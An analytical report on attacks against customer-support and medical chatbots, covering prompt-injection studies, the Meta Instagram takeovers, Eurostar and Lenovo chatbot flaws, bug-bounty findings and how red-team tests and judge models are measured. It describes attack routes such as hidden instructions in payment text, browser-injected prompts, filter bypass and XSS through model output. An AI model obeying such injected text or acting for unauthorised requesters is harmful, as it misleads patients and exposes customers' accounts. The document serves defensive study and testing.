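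The outsider needed no access to the customer's phone. The fake request appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions, so it would have been more convincing than most phishing emails. bunq already had filters, but the description on its own resembled ordinary payment text. It became dangerous only when combined with the customer's question and the model's access to the account.

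Vissers and Van hamme report no real victims and do not say how many attempts the demonstration took. Blue41 sells software that monitors such assistants, so it has an interest in publicising the risk. The case is still valuable because, unlike most academic tests, it involved a real bank's assistant with its filters running. Blue41 and bunq confirmed that bunq's changes stopped the attack, though the account describes those changes only in general terms.

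Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. This shows that criminals are trying related methods, but not how often they work.

### Unsafe medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios, and five doctors on the research team rated the potential harm in each. The unsafe advice ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

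In each six-turn conversation, the patient described a problem, discussed it and asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn, then the patient asked about safety and the model gave follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. Some were tailored to the patient's circumstances, while others cited invented research or guidelines. The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it, producing 108 injected and 108 control dialogues.

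| Model | Unsafe advice at the main recommendation | Unsafe advice at the later turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control dialogues produced the unsafe recommendation, so the injection caused most of the failures. The 69.4 per cent is worrying because the patient had asked about safety by then, which gave the model a chance to correct itself. For opioids, however, the injection accounts for only part of the later result, because unsafe advice appeared at the last turn in 18 of 36 injected dialogues but also, in a milder form, in 10 of 36 controls.

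Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six of theirs. The researchers then refined the attack and ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models of October 2025. This time, code simulating malicious software in the patient's browser added the instructions to the first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which began to use the injected content in the other run and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the control runs.

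### How far the medical results extend

The study shows that these models could give dangerous advice when someone altered the patient's message, but not how often this would happen to patients. The attacker needs control of software between the patient and the model, and such software could often change the displayed answer directly. The results are therefore stronger evidence of the models' weaknesses than of how patients are most likely to be harmed.

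The route also differs from the one in the bunq case because an altered message still arrives as a user's message. A precheck classifier on the operator's server would therefore receive the hidden instructions along with the patient's words. Lee and colleagues sent the messages straight to the models, so they did not test whether such a classifier would catch them. They also did not test a complete medical product with its own safety layer. Their conclusion that chatbots are not ready for patients goes further than this evidence, although a developer who relied on the model's own safeguards would have had little protection against these attacks.

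The 108 injected dialogues cover only 36 combinations of scenario and model, each repeated three times, so they are better evidence of how consistently an attack works than of how widely it works. In the follow-up, a score of 5 out of 5 could reflect a true success rate of only about 50 per cent, so the single failure is not evidence that Claude 4.5 Sonnet was harder to manipulate than the other two models.

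### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all six models, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. Available tests of newer models mostly cover agents that browse the web or use tools, and they show much lower rates.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but strong resistance to direct attacks doesn't guarantee equal resistance to hidden instructions.

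A product's safeguards can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder reports that its successor, Opus 5, resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases.

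Success rates also depend on the attack and the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5 per cent, yet it had recommended thalidomide in all five of its runs in the medical study. The competition's figure includes contestants' failed experiments, whereas the medical researchers used an attack they had already refined. Persuading a model to give bad advice may also be easier than making it take a forbidden action.

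Repeating the medical study on a current product with its safeguards would therefore probably give a figure well below 94.4 per cent. Even a low rate could matter, because one doctored help article can reach everyone who asks about its subject. If the attack works against the operator's model at all, it may work for many of those users, since the same model answers them all from the same article.

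### Instructions inside images

Instructions can also be planted in images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on medical images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added instructions to ignore the cancer, sometimes as writing within the image that a person would be unlikely to notice. GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of the cancers without the instructions and 89 per cent with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17 to 57 per cent.

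Hospitals often receive scans from outside providers on discs or through shared servers, so an attacker could alter an image before it reaches the hospital's own systems. A support chatbot that accepts photographs or scans is similarly exposed. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, found the same weakness in video. Text shown throughout the clips cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent, and the other three models did worse.

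### False content without an instruction

An attacker can also change what a document says without adding instructions for the model. This is not prompt injection in the strict sense, and a detector that looks for commands will miss it. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between a genuine clinical guideline and a doctored copy for each of 500 invented patients. The models chose the doctored copy 40.6 per cent of the time.

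The models chose the doctored copy in 43.8 per cent of cases when it contained a planted command, and in 61.7 per cent when someone had removed a drug warning from it. In two-thirds of all wrong choices, the models described the two guidelines as equivalent. The counts for the different kinds of change add up to about 12,000, more than the 10,500 choices the models made, so the breakdown by kind of change is less certain than the overall figure.

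The test was also artificial, because the models had to choose one of two extracts and had no tools for checking them. They picked the first one 72.7 per cent of the time. They chose the genuine guideline in 82.3 per cent of cases when it came first, but in only 36.7 per cent when it came second. Many errors therefore came from the order of the extracts rather than a convincing forgery. The order would matter in a real chatbot too, since retrieval software usually ranks what it finds.

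### Answers that look normal

Users rarely see the material behind an answer, so they have to judge the answer on its own. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether anyone could detect manipulation from the answer alone. They planted instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters so that Gemma-3-27B, an open model, would leave the patient's diseases out of its summaries. A judge model that read only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the manipulated summaries.

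The researchers also used a separate model to translate Gemma's internal activity into sentences. Using these sentences, the judge flagged 49 of the 50 manipulated cases and only 1 of 50 normal ones. Like a probe, this method requires access to the model's internals. Operators without that access could instead compare the summary with the letter, which neither the judge nor the physicians had. This might well reveal a missing disease, but a patient who asked for a summary is unlikely to check it against the letter.

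Added advice can be harder to detect than missing information. In another test, planted instructions made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug. With one delivery method, all 50 answers presented the drug as one reasonable option among others. The judge flagged none of the 50 cases when it read the answers, and only 7 when it read the translated internal activity.

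## Attacks on support chatbots that can change accounts or send messages

A chatbot that can reset passwords or send emails can harm people directly, even if they never opened the chat, whereas a misleading answer harms a customer only if they believe it. CX Today's *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* lists actions that a company might reasonably let a customer-service agent take, including retrieving customer records, updating account details, issuing refunds and sending emails or text messages. These are ordinary support tasks, but they can cause harm when the software does them for the wrong person. Some are also riskier in combination, since an agent that can read records and send email can send those records to a stranger.

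Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do. In a chat, a claim to own an account is only more text, and the model cannot verify it from the conversation. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that the decision to allow an action therefore belongs in a separate policy layer that nothing in the chat can influence. For an action *a* on an account *x*, the rule is roughly:

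carry out *a* on *x* only if the server has identified the requester as *u*, and *u* may do *a* to *x*

If the server enforces this rule, a stranger who manipulates the model still gets nothing. Account recovery is the hardest case, because someone who is locked out cannot prove who they are by logging in. The server has to rely on something the owner registered earlier, such as an email address or phone number.

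### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could take actions such as resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). It had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of their accounts, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. In the same announcement, Meta reported that separate AI systems had prevented an account takeover in early tests after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless on its own.

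At the end of May, attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs (2026) reported that intruders had defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the original report, also lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a victim. The attackers also claimed to have seized short, collectible account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

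According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug stopped the system from checking whether the email address supplied with a password reset request matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the reset link to an address that had no connection with the account. Press reports, based largely on the attackers' own videos, say the assistant added the new address to the account and confirmed it with a code. The two versions differ on whether the address was added, but the same check is missing in both. A code sent to a new address proves only that the requester can read mail there, not that they own the account.

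The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) confirm the reported size of the breach. Meta's entry lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. If the attacks began on 17 April, they continued for 44 days before Meta noticed. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the listing also shows that the attacks lasted until early June, but the listing gives no end date.

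The start and end dates of the attacks are uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that attacks continued after Meta announced a fix.

The total of 20,225 may be too high. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an intruder had probably entered. In the Nebraska letter, Meta called its count of 37 for that state an upper bound because the account owners may have made some of the logins. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* makes the same point about the national figure. But the count leaves out everyone whose password an attacker reset without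 managing to log in.

Two-factor authentication, the most common form of multi-factor authentication, requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The attack failed against accounts that used it. Krebs noted that the attackers themselves said so, and Meta said the same in its letter. An early report, SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers*, had described the attack as bypassing two-factor authentication, but Engadget corrected its own article on 10 June to explain that attackers could trigger resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. The login system enforced the second factor separately, so the failure in the recovery tool did not remove it.

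Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had issued. It then put the affected accounts behind a security checkpoint and told their owners to choose new passwords. On 1 June, a spokesperson said the issue was resolved. But according to the letter four days later, Meta had yet to repair the email check and would do so before relaunching the tool, so the first fix was to switch the tool off.

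A working check also turns away legitimate owners who have lost access to their registered email address, and they are among the users who most need help with recovery. 404 Media reports that people whose accounts had been stolen could find no way to reach a human. An operator that tightens its automated recovery needs to give these users another way to regain their accounts.

### Prompt injection or a missing identity check

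Meta maintains that its AI was not at fault. The letter says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the breach to a separate piece of code. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* blamed failed internal checks. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, because Meta had given a chatbot the power to rush through the entire recovery process.

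Others call the Instagram hijackings a form of prompt injection, including Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos, quoted by the AI software vendor Arthur. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* takes a similar view, but adds that the software the assistant could call lacked a hard safeguard. Bradbury (2026), in *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, explains the case as a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models in general.

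Bradbury's description fits the attack better than "prompt injection" does, because Meta had authorised its assistant to act on requests for password resets. The attackers had no right to make requests about other people's accounts, but in the reported requests they did not try to override the assistant's rules. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably also have sent the link.

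An operator that treats the case as prompt injection might buy a better attack detector. But a thief's request can match, word for word, one from an honest customer who has changed email provider, so the operator needs information from outside the chat to tell them apart.

Meta's defence is still incomplete. The assistant worked as intended only if Meta meant it to rely on another component to verify account ownership, and Meta was responsible for making sure that component did so. In March, Meta promised rigorous testing of "each of these AI systems", but testing each part separately can miss a fault in how they connect.

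Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but argues that the many others "cannot be blocked as a class" and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. His argument is persuasive for attacks that depend on manipulating the model. However, a correct ownership check would stop every request to send a reset link to an unregistered address, however the request is worded.

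Schneier's objection is strongest in cases that no fixed rule can settle, such as a customer who claims to have lost both their phone and their email account. Human staff are also vulnerable in these cases. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support workers and as easy to trick.

### Controls that Eurostar's server did not enforce

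The international rail operator Eurostar ran a much less powerful chatbot, which answered general enquiries. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses, which the firm published in December 2025. Eurostar had designed sensible controls, but its server did not consistently enforce them. Users can change what their browsers send, so a control that relies on the browser sending unaltered data gives little protection.

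| Weakness | Check that failed | Effect that Donald demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bypass | The server verified only the newest message and trusted the browser's copy of earlier ones | Unscreened text reached the model |
| Disclosure through prompt injection | The model did not keep its instructions confidential | It revealed its system prompt and the name of the underlying model |
| Unsafe display of replies | The chat window treated the model's output as web code without cleaning it | Harmless test content appeared in his own browser |
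| Unverified identifiers | The server accepted invented labels for conversations and messages | None beyond their acceptance |

The filter bypass worked because the server never sent the altered messages to the precheck, so even a perfect one would have missed them.

Donald thought the last two weaknesses might allow an attack on other users, but he did not test this. He said the prompt injection did not expose anyone else's data. Eurostar says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts or internal systems, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*.

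In a rebuttal, mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red-teaming language models, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability requires both a breach of a security boundary and demonstrated harm. Getting past the filter of a public help chatbot without tools gains an attacker very little, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. mldangelo accepts that the unsafe display was a real, low-severity bug, which could become serious if support staff viewed the same conversations.

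The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Donald also thought the larger risk would come once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details. The same faults would deserve a much higher rating in a chatbot that could change bookings, so an operator needs to reassess old, minor findings whenever it gives a chatbot new powers.

Pen Test Partners recommended that Eurostar enforce the filter's decisions on the server, verify identifiers and stop displaying the model's output as raw web code. According to Willing, the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald, quoted in the same article, wondered whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

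### From the customer's chat to the support desk

Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, could produce output that ran an attacker's code in the browsers of support staff who opened the conversation. This type of flaw, called cross-site scripting (XSS), has long been known. Cybernews researchers found it in Lena and disclosed it in August 2025 in *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025).

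A single message could lead Lena, which ran on GPT-4, to write a reply containing such code. Lenovo's software neither removed the code nor displayed it as plain text. It also saved the reply with the rest of the conversation, so the code could run again in the browser of the support agent who took over the chat.

The researchers showed that the flaw could expose session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a person logged in to a website. Someone with a support agent's cookie could enter the support platform as that agent without a password and potentially read other customers' conversations. Cybernews also says an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but its researchers did not try this. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken corrective action. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear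 whether criminals had exploited the flaw first.

The case suggests that handing a conversation to human staff can create risks of its own. A staff member's computer usually has more access than the chatbot, and a user can often trigger a transfer just by asking. In a mental health service, a stolen staff session could expose conversations with many people in crisis. An output check that looks for dangerous advice would probably miss the problem, since the reply could contain code without giving any harmful advice. Web developers had made cross-site scripting less common before chatbots arrived, and Cybernews recommends applying their precautions to the text that models produce.

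### Who sent the message and who approved it

Inti De Ceukelaire tested a wider range of customer-service agents. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), based on his talk at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports that a few weekends of this work earned more than $50,000.

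Several findings concern agents that handle email as well as chat. Some did not properly verify that a message came from the customer named as its sender, so they could disclose that customer's data or act on the account. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a more ordinary feature, the option to receive a chat transcript by email. In some products, an attacker could use it to make the company send a phishing email from its own support address, so a recipient who checked the sender would see a genuine address.

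Other agents asked for proof of identity but handled it badly. One limited the number of wrong codes a person could enter, but attackers could evade the limit. Some companies also ran telephone support with weaker checks on the same accounts. An attacker can choose the weakest channel, so the strength of the chatbot's check may not matter much.

Some agents also treated comments by members of the public as official company information because both appeared on the company's website. Others could mistake an outsider's text for a record of staff approval, and one example ends with an unauthorised refund of $4,200.

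Ayoub and De Ceukelaire are especially sceptical of human approval. In some attacks, the person and the model received different versions of the same message, so the person could approve a request that looked routine while the model acted on a different one. Approval still has value, but someone authorising a refund, for example, should see the amount and recipient as the payment system will process them, without having to rely on the customer's message or the model's summary.

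The bounties suggest that companies took many of these flaws seriously, though Google's Chrome programme declined to fix a related flaw in its browser assistant. The total does not show how common the flaws are, because the article does not report how many companies De Ceukelaire tested or how many of his attempts failed. Intigriti profits from interest in bug bounties.

### Model failures and ordinary software failures

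| Case | Model's judgement | Classifier or filter | Ordinary software security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Accepted a stranger's request that an honest customer might also have made | No reported role | The system did not compare the supplied email address with the registered one |
| Eurostar | Revealed its instructions | Examined only the newest message | The server trusted the browser, and the chat window displayed unsafe output |
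| Lenovo | Wrote code at a customer's request | No effective screening of input or output | The website ran the model's output as code |
| De Ceukelaire's tests | Followed people who had no right to give orders | Little reported | Software did not reliably verify senders, limit attempts or separate official sources from public ones |

Ordinary software security failed in all four cases. The people who found the flaws were partly looking for faults of this kind, so the pattern may exaggerate how often such faults are to blame. The cases do show that an operator can prevent serious harm without making its model impossible to deceive. In the Lenovo case, the model wrote the code, but the code would have been harmless if the website had displayed it as plain text.

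None of these cases clearly depended on a classifier misjudging a message it had examined in full, so they are poor evidence on whether a more accurate detector would have helped.

Identity and permission checks also have limits. In the bunq case, verifying the customer's identity would not have prevented the attack, because the customer was entitled to see the payment records that the model misused. A server can enforce permissions perfectly and still act for the wrong person if it misattributes the request, as happened with ServiceNow's agents.

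### What incident reports cannot show

The share of attacks that succeed is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attempted attacks

Incident reports give, at best, the number of successful attacks, which isn't enough to calculate a success rate. Meta has not disclosed how many attempts its assistant refused or how many two-factor authentication stopped. If attackers made 25,000 attempts, 20,225 takeovers would mean a success rate of 81 per cent. With two million attempts, the rate would be about 1 per cent. The harm to the victims is the same in either case, but the lower rate would suggest that something usually prevented the attack.

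Disclosures by researchers are even more selective, because bounty programmes pay for flaws, not for evidence that a product withstood an attack. The cases also can't show whether chatbots are easier to deceive than the human staff they replace. Comparing the two would require exposing both to similar attacks and counting the honest customers each helped.

Quiet attacks are even harder to count. Meta discovered the takeovers on the same weekend that intruders defaced famous accounts and instructions spread publicly. An intruder who only read private messages would have been harder to notice. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed, so they could have read a great deal.

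Companies can also lose reports that outsiders send them. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* recounts that Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar on 11 June 2025, received no response, and reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its handling of such reports and had no record of the first one. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Donald asked how many other disclosures had been lost in the changeover.

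Of the three companies named in the table, one sells computers, one sells train travel and one runs social networks. The table includes no crisis line or clinic. This may be because health services give their chatbots fewer powers, because fewer outsiders have permission to test them, or because their operators have not noticed or published what went wrong.

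## How red-team tests and audits are run and what they show

Red teams attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They can record every attempt, including the failed ones that incident reports leave out. People who review stored conversations can also count the ones that went well. But published failure rates for mental health chatbots still range from well under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Much of that range comes from what the testers counted and who was talking to the chatbot, not from differences between products.

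### Deciding what counts as a failure

A tester begins by stating what the adversary can see and change, and what they want. A stranger in a public chat window and someone who can edit a help article have different access, so a result for one is poor evidence about the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the tester's specification a threat model, and theirs also includes the range of harmful goals and an exact criterion for success. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both studies set out to measure the same thing and measured it accurately.

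Many studies fall short of this. The researchers examined ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had presented as political requests forbidden by OpenAI. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model could therefore answer several of them properly and still look unsafe.

People who know the field have to define what counts as harm from a support chatbot. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) argues that red-teaming in mental health must become a clinical discipline, because replies without prohibited language can still harm a particular patient. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, risk was highest when otherwise supportive replies reinforced the psychological mechanism behind a simulated user's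 vulnerability. A security tester looking for forbidden content would probably pass those replies.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to define clinical criteria for testing chatbots. The study tested chatbots on simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians with between 2 and 26 years of experience wrote and reviewed the scenarios, then helped refine the scoring rules over 11 rounds of discussion and trial scoring. The final 22 criteria penalise missed chances to help as well as harmful replies, so a chatbot cannot score well just by declining to engage.

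Testers also have to decide whether to test the model or the whole product. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of responses to suicide risk developed largely at the mental health company Spring Health, scores only the text a model returns and excludes pop-up helplines and any transfer to a person. This makes models easy to compare, but a product gets the same score whether its handoff to a person works well or is broken. Testing the whole product shows what users would experience, while testing the model separately helps locate the source of a failure.

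### Controls and repeated attempts

Including harmless test cases prevents a chatbot from earning a perfect score by treating everyone as an emergency, but only if testers score its replies to those cases. In VERA-MH, 10 of the 100 simulated users have no suicide risk. But scoring stops once the judge model finds no risk in a conversation, so a chatbot that urged these users to call a helpline would apparently lose no points.

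Another control isolates the effect of a single change in the user's behaviour. Mock and colleagues ran a conversation up to a chosen point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it, the chatbots failed to keep limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The rise appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots. Since the copies were identical up to the teenager's reply, the pushback is the most likely cause. The comparison leaves out conversations in which the chatbot never set a limit, and those may be the worst ones.

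Repetition matters because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If an attack has a probability *p* of working on each independent attempt, the probability that it works at least once in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one, but the study reported their success rates, 89 and 31 per cent, as though they measured the same thing.

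The researchers also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak. They asked each one 50 times, at a setting that makes replies unusually varied, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An operator can use the success rate per attempt to estimate how often a casual attempt will work, and the rate after many attempts to estimate whether a persistent person will eventually get through. Neither estimate is possible if a report gives a rate without the number of attempts.

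### Checking the judge

Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so a judge model usually decides which ones are harmful. Its mistakes feed directly into the result. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, the expected result is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from both. On the first chatbot, the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful replies but also flags 30 per cent of safe ones, so the reported rate of harmful replies is 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, so the reported rate is 46 per cent. The second chatbot looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately for each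 chatbot and each kind of attack.

Automated judges can be very inaccurate on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels, using a collection of 6,642 labelled replies from four open models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. The test was harder than ordinary judging, because another automated judge had already marked every reply as harmful and the obviously safe ones were missing. But studies count replies marked as harmful as successful attacks, so harmless replies marked by mistake inflate the reported success rate.

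Judges seem to do better with narrower questions. The judge in VERA-MH answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, instead of giving one overall verdict. Its agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other. The test used simulated conversations about suicide risk without deliberate attacks, so the judge might do worse on manipulated replies.

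Testers also need to check that simulated users behave as intended. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, clinicians rated how openly the simulated users disclosed their risk. Fewer than half of the ratings exactly matched the intended level, although most were just one category off. A simulated user who was supposed to hint at danger may have stated it plainly, which would make the chatbot's task easier than intended.

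### Disclosure and retesting

Testers who find a serious fault should tell the operator privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. They may also need to withhold some material permanently. Mock and colleagues published their scoring rules and methods but not the full scenarios and transcripts, because some involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Outsiders can therefore use the method but cannot repeat the exact test.

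A retest should include the reported attack, new versions of it, older attacks that the system used to stop, and harmless messages that resemble these attacks. An operator can block one known phrase and leave the underlying weakness in place, or fix a detector in a way that makes it miss other attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

### Six kinds of test

| Method | What it finds best | Main weakness |
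|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Differences between models or versions | Developers may fix the known prompts and little else |
| Clinician role-play | Replies that are clinically poor but contain nothing forbidden | Small samples, and clinicians may not write as patients do |
| Automated simulated users | Failures that develop over a conversation | The simulated user and the judge can both be wrong |
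| Adaptive attack | Weaknesses that appear when an attacker learns from each refusal | The result depends on the attacker's skill and budget |
| Authorised penetration test | Faults in servers, permissions and displays | Covers one product at one time |
| Audit of real conversations | Failures that users actually experience | Contains few crises and probably very few skilled attackers |

Fixed prompt sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become less useful over time. Nearly every recent model now resists the scripted self-harm jailbreak that several chatbots failed to resist in 2025, so the script no longer separates strong safeguards from weak ones. Penetration tests are much less standardised, but they can find faults that no list of prompts would reveal, such as the Eurostar server's failure to check earlier messages.

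Role-play by clinicians can uncover failures that would pass a security test. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 40 practising professionals and three trainees. Each played several invented clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. The participants worded the messages themselves and assessed each reply before continuing, which produced 829 assessed replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b.

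The model's replies nearly always expressed empathy, but only 14 per cent invited the client to keep talking. These invitations became rarer as signs of risk accumulated, and by the seventh message one was about one-sixth as likely as at the start. A reply could fail in this way without containing anything dangerous, so a test that equates refusal with safety would have missed the problem. The study covered only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, and only one person assessed each reply, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models or conversations.

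Simulated users make far larger tests possible. MindGuard's developers used them to test whether a classifier changed a chatbot's replies. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, which failed 43.3 per cent of the applicable criteria by default. The chatbots failed 24.9 per cent when a system prompt gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

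The improvement was uneven. The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54 to 15 per cent, but failures to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent. Failures on self-harm stayed close to 75 per cent of the conversations in which it came up. An operator that looked only at the overall score would see a large gain in safety and miss that the prompt had done almost nothing for some of the users in most danger.

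### MHSafeEval and its broad definition of harm

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, April 2026) combines simulated users with attacks that adapt. A program plays a counselling client with one of 58 psychological profiles. In conversations of up to ten turns, it tries to elicit one of 28 harmful behaviours from the chatbot counsellor, ranging from abusive language to encouraging dependence on the counsellor. A judge model rates the counsellor's replies for harm from 1 to 5. If the rating is too low to count as a success, the program revises its approach and tries again, up to five times.

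The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They also adapted three general jailbreak methods to the same goals and success criterion.

| Method | Lowest success rate among the eight models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MHSafeEval | 0.914 | 0.997 |
| MHSafeEval, first attempt only | 0.529 | 0.873 |
| X-Teaming, a multi-turn method | 0.693 | 0.937 |
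| PAIR, a single-turn method | 0.240 | 0.516 |
| TAP, a single-turn method | 0.014 | 0.315 |

The advantage over single-turn methods seems to come largely from the length of the conversation. Without its multi-turn component, MHSafeEval's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98 to 16 per cent. X-Teaming, which also uses several turns, came much closer to MHSafeEval than the other two methods did. A support chatbot that has passed only single-message tests could therefore have many failures of this kind.

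The success rates are much weaker evidence about severe harm. An attack counted as successful if the judge rated the conversation 2 or higher, and the judge's instructions label a 2 "Minimal Concern". In one example rated 2, a client reports that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor acknowledges that exclusion is painful, then gently suggests considering other explanations. This reply could undermine the client's trust in their own judgement, but many people would see it as ordinary counselling.

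The researchers tested models as counsellors and did not measure whether a separate safety layer would have caught the messages or replies, so 0.997 is not the rate at which attackers got past a classifier. A slightly dismissive reply would pass most output checks because they are designed to detect other problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected in 85.9 per cent of cases, yet the attack success rate against it was 97.0 per cent, so a model can evidently set a boundary and still be marked as harmful.

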